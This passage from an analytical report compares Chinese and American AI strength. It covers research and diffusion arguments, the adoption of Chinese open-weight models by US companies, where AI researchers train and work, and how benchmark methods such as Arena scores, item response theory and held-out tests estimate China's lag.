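Huang concludes, unusually, that China should not spend heavily on basic research. Foreign governments block China's access to technologies but can't block its access to scientific knowledge, so China can use discoveries made elsewhere and spend its money on applying them. If Huang is right, premise 1 matters less than it seems, because a country could reach the frontier without leading in research. The advice is slightly dated, because the leading American companies now keep much of what they learn to themselves.

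A lot of progress at the frontier has always been "1 to 10", so China's weakness at "0 to 1" offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and the hard part was making a model that large work. DeepSeek did not invent the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of a model for each token, but Luong credits the company with popularising it at large scale in open models. If frontier AI consists largely of improving known methods and running them efficiently, it requires skills close to China's supposed specialty.

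How far this goes depends on the kind of engineering. China's success with high-speed rail and mobile payments shows that it can organise large projects, but nobody trains a better language model by building trains. The same is true of many of the 74 technologies in ASPI's tracker. The fields that matter more directly are these:

- **Chips** matter most, and China is weakest here. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Huang notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B reached about 90% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 at running models, but the A100 dates from 2020.
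- **Electric power** is a Chinese strength. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to Luong. Cheap power is of limited use without good chips to run on it, and data centres in these regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity in 2025.
- **Data centres** favour the United States, which has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country. The count ignores size, so it is only a rough guide to computing capacity.
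- **Robotics** is a Chinese strength with an uncertain connection to frontier models. Luong argues that AI in factories produces data that nobody can collect from the internet, which improves the models and leads to more use. Many Chinese researchers also expect general AI to come from machines that act in the physical world.

Luong's argument about factory data is plausible for robots and inspection systems. It is more speculative for general-purpose models, which probably won't learn much about mathematics or law from images of parts on a production line. The Guangdong factory's gains were also modest, with a 20% cut in its equipment repair rate and savings of about $140,000 a year.

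Premise 2 looks right about power and about China's ability to refine and run models efficiently. But it is wrong about chips, and skill in the other fields can't fully make up for that.

### Ding's diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that debates like this one concentrate on the wrong thing. In Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and in a later essay, Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, the argument runs as follows:

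1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It keeps improving, it has uses in most industries, and it pays off fully only when those industries change how they work.
2. The economic gains therefore come mostly from wide use, and being first with an invention matters less.
3. Countries that are good at inventing (innovation capacity) are usually also good at spreading inventions (diffusion capacity), but not always.
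4. Papers, patents and research budgets measure the ability to invent. Observers who rely on them will overrate a country that invents well and spreads its inventions badly.

Ding's example of such a country is the Soviet Union. It put the first satellite into orbit and employed huge numbers of scientists, and many Western observers after the Second World War took this as a sign of general technological strength. But Soviet factories were slow to adopt new methods, because managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets and installing new machinery could make them miss those targets. Observers would have made better forecasts if they had looked at the factories as well as the laboratories.

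Ding believes that China has a milder form of the same problem. To measure it, Ding took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries from a United Nations agency, and sorted some of its indicators into two groups. The quality of a country's top three universities counts towards innovation, for instance, and links between universities and businesses count towards diffusion. The average world rankings were:

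| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at inventing but 20 places behind at spreading inventions. Ding adds that China ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, and that Chinese companies used cloud computing less than half as much as American ones in 2018. They had also been slow to adopt industrial robots and digital factories, he says. Ding told senators that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". He expected the American lead in AI to last and argued that fear of China was a poor reason to avoid regulating AI.

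The general argument is strong, but the evidence about China was already getting old in 2023, since the ranking for information technology is from 2017. Averaging ranks is also crude, because the result depends on which indicators go into which group. The Soviet comparison only partly fits, since most Chinese companies will lose customers to competitors if they fall behind. Ding's claim in the testimony that Chinese language models were years behind has not held up, and recent estimates put the gap at months.

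Ding limits the argument to economic growth. Military power may depend more on being first, although armed forces can also be slow to adopt a new system widely. The argument is therefore more relevant to who gets rich from AI than to premise 4.

### Adoption since 2025

Robots are the clearest case against Ding's conclusion. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,200. China has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. Still, it is hard to call China slow to adopt robots when it installs more than eight times as many as the United States. The figures don't show how many of the robots use AI, and many industrial robots just repeat a fixed set of movements, which requires no machine learning.

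Figures on AI use by ordinary people support Ding. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in China and 28.3% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft had weaker data for China, so the true gap could be smaller. Because China has about four times as many people, even these percentages would give it more than twice as many users. But Ding's theory is about how thoroughly a technology spreads through an economy, so the percentage matters more here than the total.

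The Chinese government now seems to agree with Ding. Its 2017 plan aimed at leadership in innovation, but in August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which Luong says makes wide adoption the main goal of Chinese AI policy. The initiative sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government, and the authorities also subsidise the cost of using models. These measures are evidence of intent, but subsidies can produce capacity that nobody needs, as the idle data centres in the west of the country show, and subsidised use may be shallow too.

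There is better evidence on science, one of the initiative's priorities. Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026), in *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, looked for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, in scientific publications from 2012 to 2024. They used language models to read the papers and identify cases where researchers had actually used a foundation model, since a paper can mention or cite one without using it. They found that:

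- China and the United States together accounted for about 53% of adoptions over the last five years. Their totals for the period were similar, but China was well ahead in 2024.
- China also led in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. This often takes data, expertise and computing power, so it is a sign of more than casual use.
- American papers used larger models, 2.2 times as large on average by 2024.
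- American papers that used foundation models had more scientific impact, even when the models were of similar size.

Chinese scientists have plainly not been slow to adopt AI. But China publishes more papers than the United States, so it would probably have more papers that use AI even if its scientists were no more inclined to use it. The citation habits that make Chinese papers look weaker in other fields may also partly explain the difference in impact.

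Ding's conclusion now seems about half right. China is no longer a slow adopter of AI in manufacturing or science, but its people appear to use AI less than Americans do. Ding's "implementation gap" is hard to confirm or rule out without knowing what share of ordinary companies in each country rely on AI in their daily work.

### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese models are also spreading abroad, and developers like to build on them. In August 2025 they overtook American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to Luong. By the end of that year developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the public, however, uses American products. American services received 93% of the world's visits to language-model sites in August 2025, and in December ChatGPT had about 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek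 451 million.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their finding that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The committees also concluded that no American open-weight model matches their price and performance.

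IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that the lawmakers examined. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the underlying model. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Anysphere had described Composer 2 as comparable to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere's own training deserves some of the credit, but the company is unlikely to have chosen a poor base.

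These companies could have used any American model, so their choices are good evidence for the engineering half of premise 2. The low prices are weaker evidence. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. The price gap could reflect efficient engineering, but the House Homeland Security Committee points out that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive state investment and subsidised computing power. The committees also attribute much of China's progress to copying the outputs of American models.

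The chairs compare the situation to Huawei's, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American alternative. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a model can end up inside a product without the customer knowing. But DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the one exception, which is part of a larger system, would take about six months to replace. Switching would be inconvenient for DoorDash, but much less so than replacing a phone network.

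It's also unclear how much China gains from this kind of adoption. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. This greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China, and it means Alibaba can learn little from how Airbnb uses the models. Moonshot and Alibaba gain a reputation and a community of developers, and they may charge later, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms. But if Ding is right that the gains from a general-purpose technology go to whoever uses it widely, an American company that runs a free Chinese model adds to American productivity.

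## AI researchers: where they train and where they work

Research capacity also depends on people. Counting researchers can avoid some of the problems with counting papers and patents, because a researcher at a company that publishes nothing still adds to a country's capacity. But most studies find researchers through conference papers, so their counts still depend on who publishes.

The result depends on whether researchers are classified by nationality, place of training, or place of work. According to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin finished a first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and returned to China in 2023 to start the company. Yang counts as Chinese by nationality, partly American by training, and, by place of work, American in 2019 but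 Chinese now.

Studies seldom have data on researchers' nationality, so they use the country of the first degree instead. They therefore count someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston as American. An employer's country can be ambiguous too, because an American company may run a laboratory in China. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote the ResNet paper, the most-cited research of this century by *Nature*'s count, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing (凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026).

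### Conference authors by origin and workplace

Most figures on where AI researchers train and work come from studies of authors at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, was the first to produce them this way. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up every author's degrees and employer on LinkedIn and personal websites, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. NeurIPS accepted roughly a fifth to a quarter of submissions in those years, so the authors are good researchers but not a tiny elite.

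In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced a much larger group from that conference in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They used the career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission site (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026), and had full histories for about 40% of the conference's 25,677 authors.

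| Study | Conference year | Authors traced | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| The Economist | 2025 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

In 2019 China was already the largest source of AI researchers, ahead of the United States at 20%, but more than five times as many researchers worked in the United States as in China. By 2025 China led both as a source of researchers and as a place where they worked. The Economist found that about three in five researchers with a Chinese first degree stayed in China for postgraduate study. They made up only about 31% of all the authors.

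The two studies of the 2025 conference differ by 6 points on first degrees, a bit more than sampling error should produce. The 60% of authors missing from Ma and Yang's data may have a different mix of backgrounds. But both studies put China ahead as a workplace by a similar ratio, and errors of this size are far too small to explain the change since 2019.

Some arithmetic shows where China's gain came from. In Ma and Yang's data, 69% of researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, as 凤凰网 reports. The share of all researchers who both started in China and work there is:

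started and work in China = share with a Chinese first degree × share of those who stay

This gives about 26% for 2022 (46% × 57%) and about 39% for 2025 (57% × 69%). Roughly half of the rise comes from China producing more researchers and half from more of them staying.

The 39% who took their first degree in China and stayed make up nearly all of the 41% of authors who work there, so very few foreigners work in China. By contrast, 34% of the authors work in the United States, but only about 12% both took their first degree there and stayed (89% of the 13% with American first degrees). Roughly two-thirds of those working in the United States therefore came from abroad.

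China has had little success recruiting foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous research grants. In 2025, there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every person who had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). American immigration rules can therefore badly damage American research, while foreign governments have little influence over China's supply of researchers.

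Counts of NeurIPS authors, like counts of papers, miss unpublished company work, and The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Google had the most authors in 2022, but by 2025 Peking and Tsinghua universities held the top two places. Google is still a major force in AI, so some of this shift probably reflects what people publish rather than where the best researchers work.

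### Who stays and who returns

To find out whether Chinese researchers in the United States are going home, Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would rule out a mass return.

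This result is compatible with China's gains, because everyone in the group had reached the United States by 2019. It excludes people who finished their degrees later or never left China. More recent graduates seem more likely to return. According to The Economist, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, and 28% had by 2025. A doctoral student at the University of Texas gave KrASIA a similar estimate of 30%, based on people the student knew.

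Stanford HAI reports a much steeper change, a fall of 89% since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, with a fall of 80% in the last year alone. This sounds like a count of arrivals. But the migration data in the index, which come from the company Zeki, measure something else:

net flow = arrivals − departures

Zeki finds people through their papers, datasets and models, and the index averages their net flow over 12 months. The US index fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals hold steady. For example, if 500 people arrived each year and departures rose from 175 to 474, net flow would fall by 92%, from 325 to 26.

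The United States was still gaining people in 2025, adding to the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors it already had. Zeki identifies only talent outside China, so its figure is poor evidence about the balance between the United States and China. It better supports the conclusion that the United States has become less attractive to researchers in general.

Chinese researchers have several reasons to avoid studying or working in the United States. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had searched their own or their colleagues' devices.

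China has also become a better place to do this work. Recruitment programmes offer salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), and Chinese companies had booths at NeurIPS in 2025 to recruit returnees. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, left for the Chinese internet company Tencent. Personal motives matter too. A former MIT researcher who joined Z.ai said "I came back for my wife", according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026).

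The same article cites Chinese government figures for 2025, when 570,600 students left to study abroad and 535,600 came back. The figures cover every subject, and the people who returned had mostly left years earlier, so the figures can't show what share of AI researchers go home. ICAS, a think tank in Washington, cites a survey in which about as many students planned to stay in the United States as planned to return to China, but many could still change their minds.

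### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's staff is the best documented of any Chinese lab's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to trace the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known employers or universities, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

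In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two newer papers, raising the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never been at an institution outside China, and 80 had an American affiliation at some point.

The individual career histories in the 2025 study look unreliable. OpenAlex often merges the records of people who share a name, and many Chinese researchers do. The American institutions listed include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell maker, all unlikely employers of language-model engineers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Such errors mostly add foreign experience that the researchers never had, so the share of home-grown staff is probably higher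 than 55%. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists some authors who are not researchers. It credits 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with labelling data, and 17 with business and compliance.

The study supports the claim that a Chinese company can build a strong model with mostly Chinese-trained people. It gives much weaker support to its other conclusion, that the United States trains researchers and then loses them. In the update, 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but that is almost inevitable in a sample of people who worked for a Chinese company. Anyone who trained in the United States and stayed at Google would not be in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang used the right method for measuring retention: they started with people in the United States, checked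 where they went, and found that most had stayed.

### Numbers and experience

One reading of these studies, which bears on premise 3, is that China now trains and keeps enough people to staff frontier labs. The supply of graduates is large. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produced more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers were growing faster.

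Frontier labs also need relatively few people. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. If Ma and Yang's 41% holds for all NeurIPS authors, more than 10,000 of them worked in China in 2025. Many are students or work on unrelated topics, but even a tenth could fill several teams of DeepSeek's size.

Alternatively, most of these 10,000 people may lack the skill that matters, experience of large training runs. Chips fail during a big run, and the model's error can suddenly shoot up. Someone then has to decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier version or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste millions of dollars. Many of these problems don't appear in small experiments, and companies rarely publish their failures. Perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have learned to handle them at the largest scale.

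Pay is indirect evidence for the second reading. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior staff at rival labs, according to an article on Magzter. It would not need to do that if the typical NeurIPS author could do the job. (Eight of the first 12 recruits to Meta's new lab had graduated from universities in mainland China, so American labs are drawing on the same supply.)

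Restrictions on movement matter more if this reading is right. Li, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), meaning unwritten know-how.

DeepSeek's work suggests that researchers can gain this experience outside American labs. Its team appears to have learned on the job by training progressively larger models, with 67 billion parameters by January 2024, 236 billion by May and 671 billion by December. The company reported that it never had to restart the last of these runs from an earlier version. According to the Hoover update, 31 people are named on all seven papers, the same number that Zegart and Johnston found on the first five. The core group therefore seems to have stayed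 together, although DeepSeek also credits people who have left.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates when it claims that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. Moonshot made the strongest Chinese models of 2026, and its founder, Yang, had previously worked at Facebook's AI lab and Google Brain. Yang is also one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who returned to China. A 10% loss looks minor in a retention rate, but it includes the founder of a company that now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

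Both readings seem partly right. China has enough capable people, and headcounts will matter less if AI systems take over more of the research. Experience training very large models is scarcer, but teams at several Chinese companies now have it, so the United States can't count on keeping it to itself. Chinese teams probably still lack experience with training runs as large as the biggest American ones. They can hire some people with that experience from American labs, but to develop it themselves they would need to do runs of that size, which would take more chips.

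## How far Chinese models trail American ones

If research strength yields frontier models, as premise 3 claims, a country with China's research record should be building them by now. The simplest check is how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Measurements of the gap in 2026 differed widely. Stanford HAI put it at 2.7% in March, which looks like parity. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind on average between January and May. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

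These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The 2.7% figure comes from votes on chatbot answers, the four-month figure from a blend of many tests, and the eight-month figure from a suite that includes private tests. The estimates also cover different models, and a single release can change the gap by months.

### The 2.7% gap

Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often model A beats model B:

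chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Under the formula, that 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. If the two models were equal, the figure would be 50%.

The 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464, but the percentage is meaningless because the formula uses only differences between scores. Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any predictions, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would raise it to 8.4%. Celsius temperatures have the same problem, since 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10.

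The 56% mostly reflects what people like in a chatbot. Votes depend on tone and layout as well as on whether the answer is right, and many visitors ask for things that both models do well. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. That result matters to people who build websites, but it is weak evidence about work that a voter can't judge at a glance, such as finding a fault in a large program.

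### CAISI's eight months

CAISI gives models tasks that have right and wrong answers, then combines the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. If pupils sit different exams, their raw marks aren't comparable, because some exams are harder. But the pattern of right and wrong answers makes it possible to estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats models as pupils and tasks as questions:

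p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. CAISI's software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures. In the spring evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Five domains had equal weight: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

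CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. (The odds are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

ratio of the odds = 10^((1,260 − 800)/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 20% of the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are 14 times as high, or about 3.5 to 1, which means it succeeds about 78% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, and the difference would be hard to notice. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's true odds are probably between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's.

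The formula assumes that a stronger model is stronger by the same amount in every area, which is false here. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%. The "14 times" figure averages over these differences, so weighting the tests differently would change it.

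CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. The six-month difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI had chosen its suite before seeing the results. A setup error is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

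There are still good reasons to be wary of CAISI's number. CAISI wrote one of its most important tests, PortBench, and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or typical. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. The weights are debatable too. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4 Pro, one covered hacking, one covered abstract reasoning and three covered mathematics, but these three domains counted equally. A Chinese developer that concentrated on coding and office work would score badly this way even if its customers were very satisfied.

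CAISI's own tests aren't the only ones that show the gap, which weakens the objection to private tests. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that an outside foundation runs, showed a similar gap, with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used eight private and nine public benchmarks. It found open models 8–10 months behind on the private ones, in line with CAISI's eight months, and 4–6 months behind on the public ones.

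### How to count a lag

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to about December 2025 and found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on item response theory and estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

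The lag averaged over every day is longer than the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out, because the lag grows between Chinese releases. If a Chinese developer matches an American model after four months, and no Chinese developer releases anything better for another six months, the lag rises from four months to ten and averages seven. "China catches up in four months" and "China is seven months behind" could then both be true of the same period.

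The same effect explains why Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ. The model was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grew because Claude Fable 5.1, the first American model to reach Kimi's level, was 29 days older by then, not because Kimi had become worse.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as "matching". For its separate estimate of the gap between open and closed models, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives the four-month average for early 2026. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average is six months. The gap in ability was about 8 ECI points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

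Because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, many people use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between China and the United States. This works reasonably well for 2026 but not for earlier years. Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models trailed by three months on average, while Chinese models trailed by seven over nearly the same period. Part of the difference comes from the matching rules, but another reason is that some of the best open models of those years were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

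Other methods give answers in the same range. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on the benchmarks of their own time, because older tests become too easy to separate new models. On the tests of 2024, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December with 94.1 points against 95.5, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Since the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, this lag implies a ratio of

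2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

So if an open model could handle a seven-hour task, a closed one could handle a task of about 12 hours.

### GLM-5.2 on public and held-out tests

Developers know which public benchmarks people look at, and their models may have seen the questions in training. A held-out benchmark avoids both problems by keeping its questions private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much this can matter. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. These are some of its scores, in percent:

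| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

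GLM-5.2 matches the best American models in mathematics, but it scores little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview on PortBench, a benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

The near-tie in mathematics is not very informative because OTIS-AIME can't separate a good model from a much better one. It has only 30 problems, all at high-school level, and every model in the table gets nearly all of them right. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

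GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 points on the private one. Chinese developers training for the public tests could explain this difference, but GLM-5.2 also does badly on ExploitBench, which is public. Hard tasks with many steps seem to produce large gaps whether or not the questions are secret. PortBench is both hard and secret, so its result can't show how much difficulty and secrecy each matter.

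The same pattern appeared before GLM-5.2. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI considered GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it resembled Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. UK AISI reached the same result on short hacking tasks but put the lag at seven months on long simulated attacks.

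GLM-5.2 is only four months behind the best American models in hacking, but its scores are much lower because the American models had just improved sharply. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. For anybody worried about cyberattacks, the difference in ability matters more than the number of months.

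### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did much better, taking third place in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, thought K3 had overturned the conventional estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by six to eight months. Fedasiuk titled his own report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

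A week later, the joint British and American evaluation found K3 well behind in hacking. K3 got less far through the simulated company network and never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did this in 20 of 41 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* names distillation as a possible reason for such uneven results.

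The evaluation had limits, though none of them comes close to explaining a result of 0 against 20. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted what the testers could run. The simulated network had no defenders. The testers also switched off the safeguards around the American models, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

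K3 could be third in the world and still far behind in hacking because the general rankings hardly tested hacking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks where a model acts through software tools), and none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. In the Artificial Analysis index, agentic and short coding tasks made up 58% of the weight.

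scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes to see how much the choice of index matters. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI. ECI gives more credit for difficult tests such as FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The ECI figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI hadn't published a score for K3, so scaling01 computed one from early results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from the spring, the bottom of that range is about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top is about the level of GPT-5.5, from April 2026. K3's lag could have been from about three to seven months, and even three months is twice the lag on the other index.

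scaling01 also makes a useful distinction between looking backward and looking forward. The usual lag looks backward, to the date when American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking lag asks how long China will need to match the best American model of today. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 projected a match in March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch. If American progress is speeding up, the forward-looking lag will be longer, and it seems the more relevant one for anyone planning policy. It is also a forecast, and forecasts in this field age badly.

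### Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and December

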